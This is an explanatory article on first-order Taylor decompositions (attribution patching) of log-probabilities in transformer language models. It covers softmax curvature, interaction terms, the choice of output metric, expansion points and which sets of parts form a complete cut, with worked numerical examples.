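# First-order Taylor decompositions of log-probabilities in neural networks, and the interactions they miss

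## What a first-order split of a log-probability is

A first-order split, or first-order Taylor decomposition, divides a change in a neural network's output into one score for each part of the input or internal computation. The scores come from a linear approximation of the network near one chosen set of values. The approximation has a separate term for each part, so the scores add up to an estimate of the total change. Because the network is nonlinear, this estimate usually differs from the actual change. Some of the difference comes from individual parts whose effects are not proportional to their size, and some from interactions, which are effects that depend on several parts changing together.

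Researchers who study how language models work internally use these splits to find which words of a prompt or parts of the model account for a prediction. They commonly split a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word) or the difference between two log-probabilities.

### From a prompt to a log-probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models are transformers, and this account of them follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

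The model starts by looking up an embedding for each token of the prompt, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. (The name has nothing to do with the residual of a split, which comes up below.)

Each layer adds to the stream twice, once through its attention heads and once through its feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and they depend on how well a "query" vector from the current position matches a "key" vector from each position being weighted. The feed-forward block treats each position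 separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neurons, and maps these back into the stream with another matrix. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block, commonly by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log-probability is the logit minus the log of that sum, here 2.41. Because the subtracted amount depends nonlinearly on all the logits, a single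 log-probability is a nonlinear function of them. The amount cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so their difference equals the difference between the two logits and is linear. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

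### Why split a prediction

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through an example with GPT-2 Small, an early and much studied language model. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model favours "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes it favour "John" instead. The aim is to find which positions and attention heads carry information about the changed word to the final position, where it flips the answer.

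Logits can be split exactly if the scale of the final normalisation is treated as fixed. Every layer adds to the residual stream and the last step is a matrix multiplication, so the logits are a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block, and one for the starting embedding. However, each term covers only a component's direct contribution to the logits. If a head in layer 3 matters because a head in layer 9 uses its output, that effect appears only in the layer 9 head's term.

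Activation patching is an experiment that can capture the indirect influence too. The researcher replaces one internal value with its value from another run, lets the rest of the model recompute, and measures the change in the output. Each replacement needs its own run, so testing millions of candidate parts takes a lot of compute. A first-order split estimates the same effects from gradients.

The gradient of the output with respect to a part is a list of slopes, one for each number in the part. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying each slope by the change in its number and adding the products gives an estimate of how much the output would change if the whole part changed. If a part consists of two numbers with slopes 0.5 and −2, and they change by 2 and 0.3, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

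### Taylor's theorem for several parts

Let F be the output, and let the parts carry the numbers 1 to n. The expansion point s is the set of values at which one takes the gradient, and the comparison point e is the set of values to which the parts move. Write dᵢ = eᵢ − sᵢ for the displacement of part i, and gᵢ for the gradient of F with respect to part i at s. Then

F(e) − F(s) = g₁ · d₁ + g₂ · d₂ + … + gₙ · dₙ + residual.

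The first-order score of part i is the product gᵢ · dᵢ, where the dot stands for the multiplication and addition described in the previous paragraph. In Nanda's example, F is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", s holds the model's internal values on the prompt where Mary gives the bag, and e holds the values on the prompt where John does. If the parts are the token embeddings, only one displacement is nonzero, so the split only identifies the word that the researcher changed. The split is more interesting when the parts are deeper in the model, such as the state of the residual stream at each position after several layers.

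The equation is true by definition, because the residual is whatever remains after the scores are summed. Taylor's theorem adds that the residual shrinks faster than the displacements as they approach zero. If every displacement is halved, the scores also halve, but the leading term of the residual falls to a quarter. Close enough to s, the residual is therefore negligible compared with the sum of the scores, unless that sum is zero. Another prompt's values may not be close enough to s for this to hold.

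The leading term comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as the numbers move. Sorted into blocks by part, with Hᵢⱼ for the block that links part i to part j, it gives

residual = ½ · (sum over all parts i of dᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ dᵢ) + (sum over all pairs i < j of dᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ dⱼ) + higher-order terms.

The diagonal blocks Hᵢᵢ each involve one part, and the off-diagonal blocks involve pairs of parts. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) make the same separation for individual input features in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, calling the terms "independent" and "interactive".

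*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) bounds the higher-order terms for a single part with displacement d by L‖d‖³/6, where L limits how fast the Hessian can change on the straight line from s to e. The bound requires a smooth function. The softmax is smooth, as are the nonlinear functions GeLU and SiLU that many transformers use. Normalisation is also smooth unless the vector has almost no spread. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, so Deng and colleagues analyse a smooth function of nearly the same shape.

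### Own curvature and interaction

The Hessian describes the error near s. For displacements of any size, one can define the same two kinds of error through measurements.

The single-part effect of part i is the change in F when part i alone moves to its value in e and every other part stays at its value in s. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write it compactly by giving each part a dial that runs from 0 to 1: the effect is F with one dial at 1, minus F with all of them at 0. The joint effect is the change when several parts move together, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define both quantities for components of a transformer. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single-part effects. For two parts, this works out as

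interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither),

where the brackets say which parts have moved. The last term has a plus sign because each of the three effects subtracts F(neither) once, and two of those effects are themselves subtracted.

The residual of the whole split then falls into two pieces, exactly and without any assumption about smallness:

residual = (sum over all parts of single-part effect minus score) + interaction of all the parts.

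The bracket holds the error from own curvature, the failure of the output to follow a straight line when one part moves alone. (Zhang and colleagues use the word "residual" for this single-part error, which is narrower than the usage here.)

For example, suppose F = x + y + xy, where x and y are the two parts, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both slopes at (0, 0) are 1 and both displacements are 1, so the scores sum to 2. But F rises from 0 to 3, so the residual is 1. Moving x or y alone raises F by 1, as the scores predict, so there is no own curvature. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, which is the entire residual.

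If F = x² and x goes from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 is 0, so the score is 0, while the output rises by 1. The residual is again 1, but this time it comes from moving x alone. A second part y does not appear in F, so the interaction between x and y is 0.

| F, moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | True change | Sum of scores | Own curvature | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y + xy | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
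| x² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x + y − xy | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If 1 means "present" and 0 means "absent", the last two rows are the logical functions AND and OR. The function xy is AND, because the output needs both parts. From (0, 0), each score is 0, and so is the effect of changing either part alone. Measuring one part at a time would therefore reveal nothing, even if the measurements were perfect. The function x + y − xy is OR. Either part is enough, so the scores count the same change twice and the interaction is negative. Nanda discusses both cases and concedes that missing the joint dependence is a real weakness of the linear estimate, best addressed by changing several parts together.

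Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, expand a product xy around arbitrary starting values. In the notation above, the change in xy is s₂d₁ + s₁d₂ + d₁d₂, which is two first-order scores and a cross term. From (2, 3) to (3, 5), the scores are 3 and 4 and the cross term is 2. They add up to 9, which matches the product's increase from 6 to 15. Each quantity's score depends on the other's starting value, so when both quantities change, both scores are zero only if both quantities start at zero.

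A part's own curvature can also hide its effect. A ReLU with a negative input has slope 0, so its score is 0 however much its input changes. Shrikumar and colleagues warn about this. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG, using sequences with only one of the patterns as negative examples, and found that gradient-based scores missed GATA.

Whether an error counts as own curvature or as interaction depends on how we divide the function into parts. If we treat x and y in x + y + xy as a single part with two coordinates, the residual of 1 is own curvature, because there is no second part to interact with. Interactions can also involve more than two parts. The function xyz changes by 1 when all three parts move from 0 to 1, but moving only one or two of them changes nothing. Its Hessian at the starting point is zero, so the second-order terms miss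 the entire change, as the scores do.

### Where the method comes from

The estimate was used on image networks before it was used on language models. Engineers who wanted smaller or faster networks needed to know how much the loss, typically the negative log-probability of the right answer, would change if they removed something. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, relied on second derivatives and took the first-order term to be zero, since training drives the gradient towards zero. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *Perforated CNNs*, used the first-order term to decide at which positions of an image a network could skip its computation. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, independently reached a similar formula and used it to remove whole feature maps, the image-network counterpart of a component.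 They noted that the product of gradient and activation averages out to about zero across examples but that its absolute value does not, and they dropped the remainder mainly because it took too much computation. Gradient times input, which Ferrando and colleagues trace to work by Denil and colleagues in 2015, applies the same arithmetic to the input and estimates, up to a change of sign, the effect of setting the input to zero. Nanda's attribution patching, from a project at Anthropic in early 2022, replaced the zero with values from a second prompt, so that the score estimated the result of activation patching. Nanda knew of no earlier gradient method with that aim, though Kramár and colleagues later credited the underlying expansion to Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda. By 2026, according to Zhang and Wang, researchers relied on low-compute approximations of this sort for broad searches through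 a model and kept direct interventions for a short list of candidates.

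## Choosing which output to split

Only a single number can be split, but a language model outputs a list of probabilities. The log-probability of the target token is a natural choice, since training a language model consists largely of raising the log-probability of the correct next token. However, even if every logit is a sum of contributions from the parts, the softmax introduces interactions by combining those contributions nonlinearly, so the first-order scores generally don't add up to the true change in log-probability.

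### The slopes and curvature of a log-probability

Write zₖ for the logit of token k, pₖ for its probability, and t for the target token. Then

log pₜ = zₜ − log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + …).

Raising the target's logit raises the first term at a rate of 1, and raising the logit of any token k raises the subtracted logarithm at a rate of pₖ. The slope of log pₜ is therefore 1 − pₜ for the target's logit and −pₖ for the logit of any other token k. The gradient is onehot(t) − p, where onehot(t) has a 1 in the target's place and 0 elsewhere, and p is the list of probabilities. With three tokens at probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the slopes for the first token's log-probability are 0.33, −0.24 and −0.09. They sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

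If the logits change by dz₁, dz₂ and so on, the first-order estimate of the change in log pₜ is

dzₜ − (p₁dz₁ + p₂dz₂ + …).

The bracketed term is the average logit change over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. To first order, the target's log-probability rises only if its logit change exceeds this average.

For the curvature, we differentiate the gradient again. The one-hot vector is constant, so only p matters. When a token's own logit rises, its probability rises at a rate of pₖ(1 − pₖ), and when the logit of another token j rises, it falls at a rate of pₖpⱼ. Collecting these rates gives the Hessian

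H = −(diag(p) − p pᵀ),

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and p pᵀ holds all the products pₖpⱼ. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) derives the same matrix for the negative log-probability, with the opposite sign. The matrix has a simple meaning when multiplied on both sides by a list of logit changes. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) works out, the result is a variance, so the second-order term in the change of log pₜ is

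½ dzᵀ H dz = −½ Varₚ(dz).

Varₚ(dz) is the average squared distance of the logit changes from their mean, again weighted by probability. It is large when the logits of plausible tokens change by very different amounts, and zero when all logits change by the same amount. Tokens with almost no probability contribute little to it.

Now let two parts contribute u and v, so that dz = u + v. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, which turns the second-order term into

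−½ Varₚ(u) − ½ Varₚ(v) − Covₚ(u, v).

The first two terms are each part's own curvature, and the last is the interaction between the parts, to second order. The covariance is positive when the two parts tend to raise the same tokens more than average, as they do when both promote the target. Once the first part has moved probability to the target, less remains for the second to move, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

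The covariance can also be negative. Suppose one part raises only the logit of a wrong token a, and the other raises only the logit of a different wrong token b. Each part alone lowers the target's probability, but when both act, a and b also take probability from each other. The target's log-probability therefore falls by less than the sum of the two separate drops, so the cross term is positive.

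H does not depend on the target token, because all the curvature comes from the subtracted logarithm, which is the same for every token. The error from this curvature is therefore the same for every target token.

### Why the estimate is never too low

Suppose that the logits are linear in the parts, as they are for the components' direct contributions under a fixed final normalisation scale. Moving the parts along a straight line then moves the logits along a straight line too, and Taylor's theorem gives the whole residual in one term:

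residual = −½ Var_q(dz).

Here q is the list of probabilities at some point on the line between the expansion point and the comparison point. We don't generally know which point, but the formula is exact. It has two useful consequences.

A variance can't be negative, so the straight-line estimate is never below the true log-probability at the comparison point. In other words, log pₜ is a concave function of the logits, and its graph never rises above a tangent. An estimated rise is therefore at least as large as the true one, while an estimated fall is too small or exact. (The estimate can even show a rise where the log-probability falls.)

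The error also has a ceiling. All the logit changes lie between the smallest and the largest, and the variance of numbers confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's width squared. It reaches that maximum when half of the probability sits at each end. Hence

overestimate ≤ (largest logit change − smallest logit change)² / 8.

The estimate is at most 0.125 too high if the logit changes span a range of 1, and at most 2 too high if they span a range of 4. The bound is often loose because the range covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens whose probability is negligible throughout.

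### An example with two tokens

In a vocabulary of two tokens with equal logits, each token has probability 0.5. Suppose two parts each add 2 to the target's logit and leave the other logit unchanged. The target's probability rises to 0.982, and its log-probability rises from −0.693 to −0.018, a true change of 0.675.

At the start, the slope for the target's logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each part raises that logit by 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores sum to 2, so the estimated log-probability is −0.693 + 2 = +1.307, which is impossible because it corresponds to a probability of about 3.7.

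Each part changes one logit by 2 and the other by 0, which at equal probabilities gives a variance of 1, so each part's own curvature contributes −½. The two parts' contributions to the logits are identical, so their covariance is also 1 and the cross term is −1. The second-order terms therefore sum to −2 and cancel the first-order scores. The corrected estimate is no change, which is too low, because a logit change of 4 is too large for the curvature at the starting point to describe the whole path. The first-order scores actually overestimate the change by 1.325, which is within the bound of 2. This error combines own curvature and interaction.

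Expanding at the end and moving the parts back gives the same two parts much smaller scores. The target now has a probability of 0.982, so the slope is only 0.018, and each part scores −0.036. The sum is −0.072, although the true change is −0.675. The log-probability is nearly flat here because the target already has almost all the probability. The second-order terms add only −0.14, since most of the curvature lies closer to the point where the two tokens are equally likely.

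The logit difference avoids these problems. It rises from 0 to 4, and its slopes with respect to the two logits are 1 and −1 everywhere, so a first-order expansion from either end splits the rise exactly into 2 + 2.

This exactness depends on the logits being linear in the parts. Suppose instead that the target's logit is the product xy of two parts that both move from 0 to 2. The logit still rises by 4, but both scores are 0, as with the AND function earlier, whether we split the log-probability or the logit difference. The estimate for the log-probability is now below the true value, because the logits are curved as well as the softmax. Splitting the logit difference removes only the error that comes from the softmax.

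### What each output measures

The probability and the single logit are the other common choices.

| Output | What a score estimates | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of t | The relative change in t's probability | Whether t's logit rose or the others fell, and further gains once t is almost certain |
| Probability of t | The change in t's probability in percentage points | Effects on t when it is nearly impossible or nearly certain |
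| Logit of t | The change in t's raw score | Whether all the other logits moved with it |
| Logit difference between t and a rival r | The change in the preference for t over r | Every other token, and whether t rose or r fell |

These outputs are closely related. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the first-order estimate for the log-probability can be rewritten as

p₁(dzₜ − dz₁) + p₂(dzₜ − dz₂) + …,

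which is an average of logit-difference scores, one against each token in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. In the two-token example, each part has a logit-difference score of 2 and the rival has a probability of 0.5, which gives the log-probability score of 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to mark the regions of an image that a classifier relies on. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit map and the maps of the other classes. The subtraction helps when the logit map for one class also highlights regions that belong to another.

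The slope of the target's probability pₜ is pₜ times the slope of log pₜ, so on a single prompt, first-order scores for the probability and the log-probability rank the parts identically. The scores differ in size and leave different residuals. Their averages over prompts also differ, because the factor pₜ gives very little weight to prompts on which the target is improbable when we average the probability scores.

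#### Single logits

A logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering an image classifier to add the same term, driven by the units in a corner of the last pooling layer, to every logit. The probabilities and the attribution maps computed from them stay exactly the same, but the maps computed from the logits, which should have located a soccer ball, are strongly distorted.

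*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that single logits tend to work in practice for ordinary models, which have no such sabotage. It suggests keeping the mean logit at zero, which removes any uniform shift. For image classifiers, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, but says logits may do better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. It also suggests the log-probability as a third option. A first-order split uses the gradient at a single point, so it is exposed to vanishing gradients when the model is confident.

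#### Probabilities

The main problem with probabilities is that the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide the parts that lower the right answer's logit.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts like the one about John and Mary, made the same change of name, and then restored one attention head at a time to its value on the original prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over heads. Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right name less likely. On the changed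 prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03, and detection required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and neither head was detected using probability, though both were still detected using the logit difference.

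This floor limits the measured effects, but a first-order estimate is linear and can go below it. A head may therefore score as harmful even though activation patching with the same output doesn't confirm it. The log-probability has no lower limit, so it doesn't have this problem.

The choice of output can also change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time, on corrupted versions of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They calculated the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 for the probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. With noise, the total effect was therefore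 larger at the last token when measured by probability, but larger at the middle tokens when measured by logit difference. They measured these effects by activation patching, which doesn't use a linear approximation, so the discrepancy comes from the outputs themselves.

#### Log-probabilities

A log-probability reflects everything that makes the target more or less likely, regardless of which tokens it competes with. This is useful for explaining why a model gives an answer a high probability, but it makes the scores less specific. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 0.2, all other tokens share the remaining 0.6, and a part of the network then adds 3 to both names' logits. The log-probability of "Mary" rises by 0.84, and the part's first-order score is 1.8. The logit difference between the names doesn't change, because the part makes a name more likely to come next without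 favoring either one.

The other weakness is saturation, which the two-token example showed at its end point. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with GPT-2 Medium and a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. As they patch later layers, the log-probability of the answer flattens out after layer 17 and no longer reflects growing confidence. A first-order split at such a point gives small scores to parts that may contribute a lot to the answer.

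#### Logit differences

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when different outputs give conflicting results. They argue that it suits the way transformers compute, since every component adds to the residual stream and so can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. Their example is a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. If "John" is the repeated name, the component adds 1 to the difference between "Mary" and "John" whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was.

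Logit differences are also easy to interpret as probability ratios. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the average logit difference between the two names is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. But a logit difference doesn't show how probable either name is. The ratio would be the same whether the probabilities were 0.66 and 0.02 or 0.0033 and 0.0001, and in the second case the model would almost always produce something else.

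The scores also depend on which token is used for comparison. If a part adds 1 to "Mary", 3 to "John" and nothing to "the", its score for "Mary" is −2 against "John" and +1 against "the". Both scores are correct because they measure different comparisons. Ferrando and colleagues say this contrastive approach explains why a model predicts one token instead of another, and note that it helps separate influences, such as grammar and meaning, that a score for one token would combine.

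A replacement can raise the logit difference simply by damaging the model. On the changed prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so damage that flattens its predictions lowers the wrong answer's logit relative to the right one's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend checking the two answers separately. This is easy in a first-order split, because the score for the difference is the right answer's logit score minus the wrong answer's, and one can report both (with the mean logit subtracted).

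Recent work still uses the logit difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure interventions by the log odds between the answers to two prompts, which is the difference between the answers' logits. They note that a common alternative, counting how often an intervention flips the preferred answer, only applies a threshold to the same quantity. Such counts are unsuitable for first-order splits because a count stays constant until an answer flips, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

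#### The whole distribution

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two full lists of token probabilities. It is the average difference between a token's log-probability under the first list and under the second, weighted by the token's probability under the first. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable output for activation patching. However, it fails in a first-order split that expands around the run that the divergence is measured against. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at that point, so all its slopes there are zero.

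When the logits are linear in the parts, the first-order estimate exceeds the true log-probability by exactly the KL divergence from the probabilities at the expansion point to those at the comparison point. In the two-token example this divergence is 1.325, which matches the error found above. The estimate is therefore accurate when the predicted probabilities have changed little overall, even if individual logits have changed a lot.

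### Why AtP* used log-probabilities

Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the right answer in AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching, even though a logit difference would remove the softmax's curvature. (The minus sign only reverses the sign of every score.) They acknowledge that the logit difference is linear in the final logits and might favour the linear estimate, but they object that it depends on the answer to the second prompt, which may not be well defined. In one of their prompt pairs, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to Jessica. In the second prompt, Ashley gives the drink, and either Michael or Jessica could sensibly receive it. Choosing one of them as the rival answer would be arbitrary, and a log-probability doesn't require that choice.

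They also compared the estimated ranking of components in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, with the true ranking under three outputs, and found some evidence that the method isn't sensitive to the choice of output. The check covers one model and one kind of prompt. It also concerns only rankings, which can be correct even when the scores are far from adding up to the true change. In the two-token example, the parts tie in every version of the split. Using the log-probability may therefore do no harm when the goal is to find the most important components, but the softmax error remains when the goal is to divide up a total.

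### Answers with several tokens

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a part's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. If a part scores 0.8 on the first token and −0.3 on the second, it scores 0.5 on the two-token answer. Running the model once on the prompt followed by the answer gives all the log-probabilities, and one gradient computation on their sum gives the total scores. Scoring each token separately requires one gradient computation per token, but it can show that a part raises the log-probability of the early tokens and has no effect on the later ones.

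The residuals add up in the same way. If the logits at every position are linear in the parts, the total estimate is still never too low, and its error is at most the sum of the bounds for the individual tokens. In a long answer, many small errors can therefore add up to a large one.

Comparing answers longer than one token reintroduces some of the softmax's nonlinearity. For example, if each word in "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" is one token, the first words follow the same prompt, so the log normalizers subtracted from their logits cancel and leave a logit difference. The second words follow different text, "San" and "Los", so their log normalizers don't cancel, and the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities is no longer linear in the logits.

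## Choosing the two points and the parts, and computing the scores

After choosing an output, we still have to choose two sets of values to compare, a place to take the gradient and a list of parts. Zhang and Nanda observe that studies of activation patching differ in choices like these, and that researchers don't agree much on which are best. First-order splits have the same problem. The options below are mostly suited to different questions, though some give scores that don't add up to any change in the output.

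### What to compare the prompt with

One of the two points is usually the model's state on the prompt under study. The simplest choice for the other is to set the part's contribution to zero. The score then covers everything the part contributes, including whatever it contributes on every prompt. A head that writes the same vector for all inputs can therefore score highly even though it has no special role in the prompt under study.

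The zero vector is also a poor reference point when the model normalises its activations. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation removes its scale, so shrinking the last residual-stream state, even a hundredfold, barely changes the logits. The slope towards the zero vector is therefore about zero, and so is the first-order score for deleting the state, even though the state determines the whole prediction.

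An average activation over many prompts keeps what is typical of a part, so the score measures the effect of its departure from the typical value. But an average of many states may be a state that no prompt produces. The definition of a component's effect in Kramár and colleagues excludes both zeros and averages, because it takes replacement values only from actual runs. (They still expect their method to work with either.)

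A matched prompt changes one fact and keeps the rest, so comparing the two prompts can show which parts carry that fact, but not how the model handles what the prompts share. In Nanda's example with John and Mary, the next word in both prompts should be a name, so the comparison can't show how the model comes to predict a name. A fixed preference for one answer can still distort the result from a single pair. Nanda found that a constant term in GPT-2 Small's final normalisation raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", out of a total logit difference of about 3. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results cancels this term.

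The second prompt can differ widely from the first. Kramár and colleagues also tried two unrelated texts, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations, and attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the most important components. However, the scores then mix the effects of every difference between the texts.

Finally, one can remove some of the text. For example, one can compare a question that follows a document with the same question alone to find out what the document contributes. Both runs are real, but the positions in the document have no counterpart in the shorter prompt, so it isn't obvious what their displacement should be.

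Even when both endpoints come from runs on real prompts, moving one part at a time creates a mixture of the two runs that neither prompt produces. Activation patching runs the model in that mixed state. A first-order score only extrapolates from the gradient at the expansion point, so it can miss unusual behaviour that the mixture causes.

### Where to take the gradient

Either run can serve as the expansion point. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the original prompt and estimate the damage from giving a part its value from the altered prompt, which tests whether the model needs the part. Nanda takes the gradient on the altered prompt and estimates how far restoring a part brings back the original answer. This tests whether the part is enough by itself, which he considers much stronger evidence than the fact that a part matters.

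The two can disagree completely. For the AND function xy, both slopes are 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so neither part is enough on its own but both are needed. For the OR function x + y − xy, both slopes are 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), so either part is enough on its own and neither is needed.

A third place to take the gradient is the midpoint, where every part has the average of its two values. The table shows the estimated rise in the output from the start to the end, using the gradient at each of the three places. The last row is the earlier example in which two parts each add 2 to the target's logit.

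| Output | True rise | Gradient at the start | Gradient at the end | Gradient at the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xy, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x + y − xy, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| xyz, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability with two tokens | 0.675 | 2 | 0.072 | 0.477 |

Expanding around the midpoint estimates the total well because the start and the end lie at equal distances on opposite sides of it. The second-order term is the same at both ends, so it cancels when we subtract. The error in the total starts with third-order terms, so the midpoint is exact for AND and OR but not for xyz.

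Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, plotted this kind of curvature in a small transformer that completes the descriptions of Python functions. As they gradually moved one internal value from the original run to the altered run, the logit difference rose along a concave curve, steep at first and then flatter. The slope at the original end therefore overestimated the rise, and the slope at the altered end would have underestimated it.

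The cancellation at the midpoint works only for the total. Midpoint scores for AND are 0.5 and 0.5, although moving either part alone from (0, 0) changes nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the general formula. If d is the displacement of the whole state and v is the displacement that one actually applies, the midpoint estimate of the effect of v leaves out the term

½ vᵀ H (v − d),

where H is the Hessian at the midpoint. The term vanishes when v = d, but usually not when v covers only some of the parts. The midpoint is therefore a good choice for dividing up a total and a questionable one for predicting the result of patching a single part.

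Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared the two kinds of gradient in real models. They took the last block's output at the final position, just before the final normalisation, and estimated how much the logit difference would change if the whole of that state came from a second prompt. In thirteen models, the midpoint estimate of the average change was typically within 0.05% to 3.8% of the truth, depending on the model. (They left out a fourteenth, Gemma-2-9B, because it passes its logits through another nonlinear function, which makes the linear estimate worse.)

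Many of their test sets contain every pair of prompts in both directions. On these sets, the estimate from gradients at the starting prompts averages the slopes at the two ends. In theory, the midpoint's error should be about half as large as this estimate's error and have the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 cases where both errors were nonzero, and the median ratio of the midpoint's error to the other was −0.52. Similarly, in the two-token example, averaging the slopes at the two ends gives 1.036, which is 0.361 too high, while the midpoint estimate is 0.198 too low. The midpoint should have a clearer advantage on test sets without the reversed pairs, though the estimate from the starting gradient was closer in one task for each of the Llama models.

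These results come from a place in the model that is easy to linearise, because only the final normalisation and a matrix multiplication follow it. The approximation may be less accurate many layers earlier. A midpoint gradient also requires an extra run, with the chosen states set to the average of their two values and the rest of the model computed from there. Averaging gradients from several points on the line between the two values takes more runs.

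### Which parts can form a split

The scores can divide up the whole change only if the parts together carry everything that differs between the two inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a set of states with this property a complete cut, and give two examples for transformers:

- the residual-stream states at all positions of one layer, if the two prompts have the same length and their positions line up;
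- the last block's output at the final position.

Everything after the cut depends only on the states at the cut and on things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights and the position numbers. Replacing all these states with their values from the comparison run therefore reproduces that run's output exactly. The joint effect of the parts equals F(e) − F(s), which one can find by running the two prompts normally.

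A single position is usually only a partial cut. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the state at either word in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because the state at the other word still comes from the original review. A partial cut can also move the answer further than replacing the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, replacing the states at both words produced 120.3% of the full change at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. None of the other six models tested went above 100%.

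The attention heads of one layer aren't a complete cut either, because the residual stream also carries information past them. Their scores add up to the score of that layer's attention output. Including the residual stream as another part would complete the cut.

#### Adding up different layers

Adding scores from successive layers counts the same influence more than once. Suppose that a number a is copied to b, b is copied to the output, and all three rise by 1. The output has slope 1 with respect to both a and b, so each scores 1, and the scores sum to 2 although the output rose by only 1. In a transformer with 24 layers, the states at all positions of any one layer already account for the full change to first order, so adding the scores for all 24 layers gives a total roughly 24 times too large.

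The same applies to heads. Nanda notes that the scores of the heads in layer 7 add up to the score of that layer's attention output, but that one can't add the score of a layer 7 head to the score of a layer 8 head. The gradient for the layer 7 head already includes whatever the head changes through layer 8, and the layer 8 head's displacement includes that change too, so the sum would count it twice.

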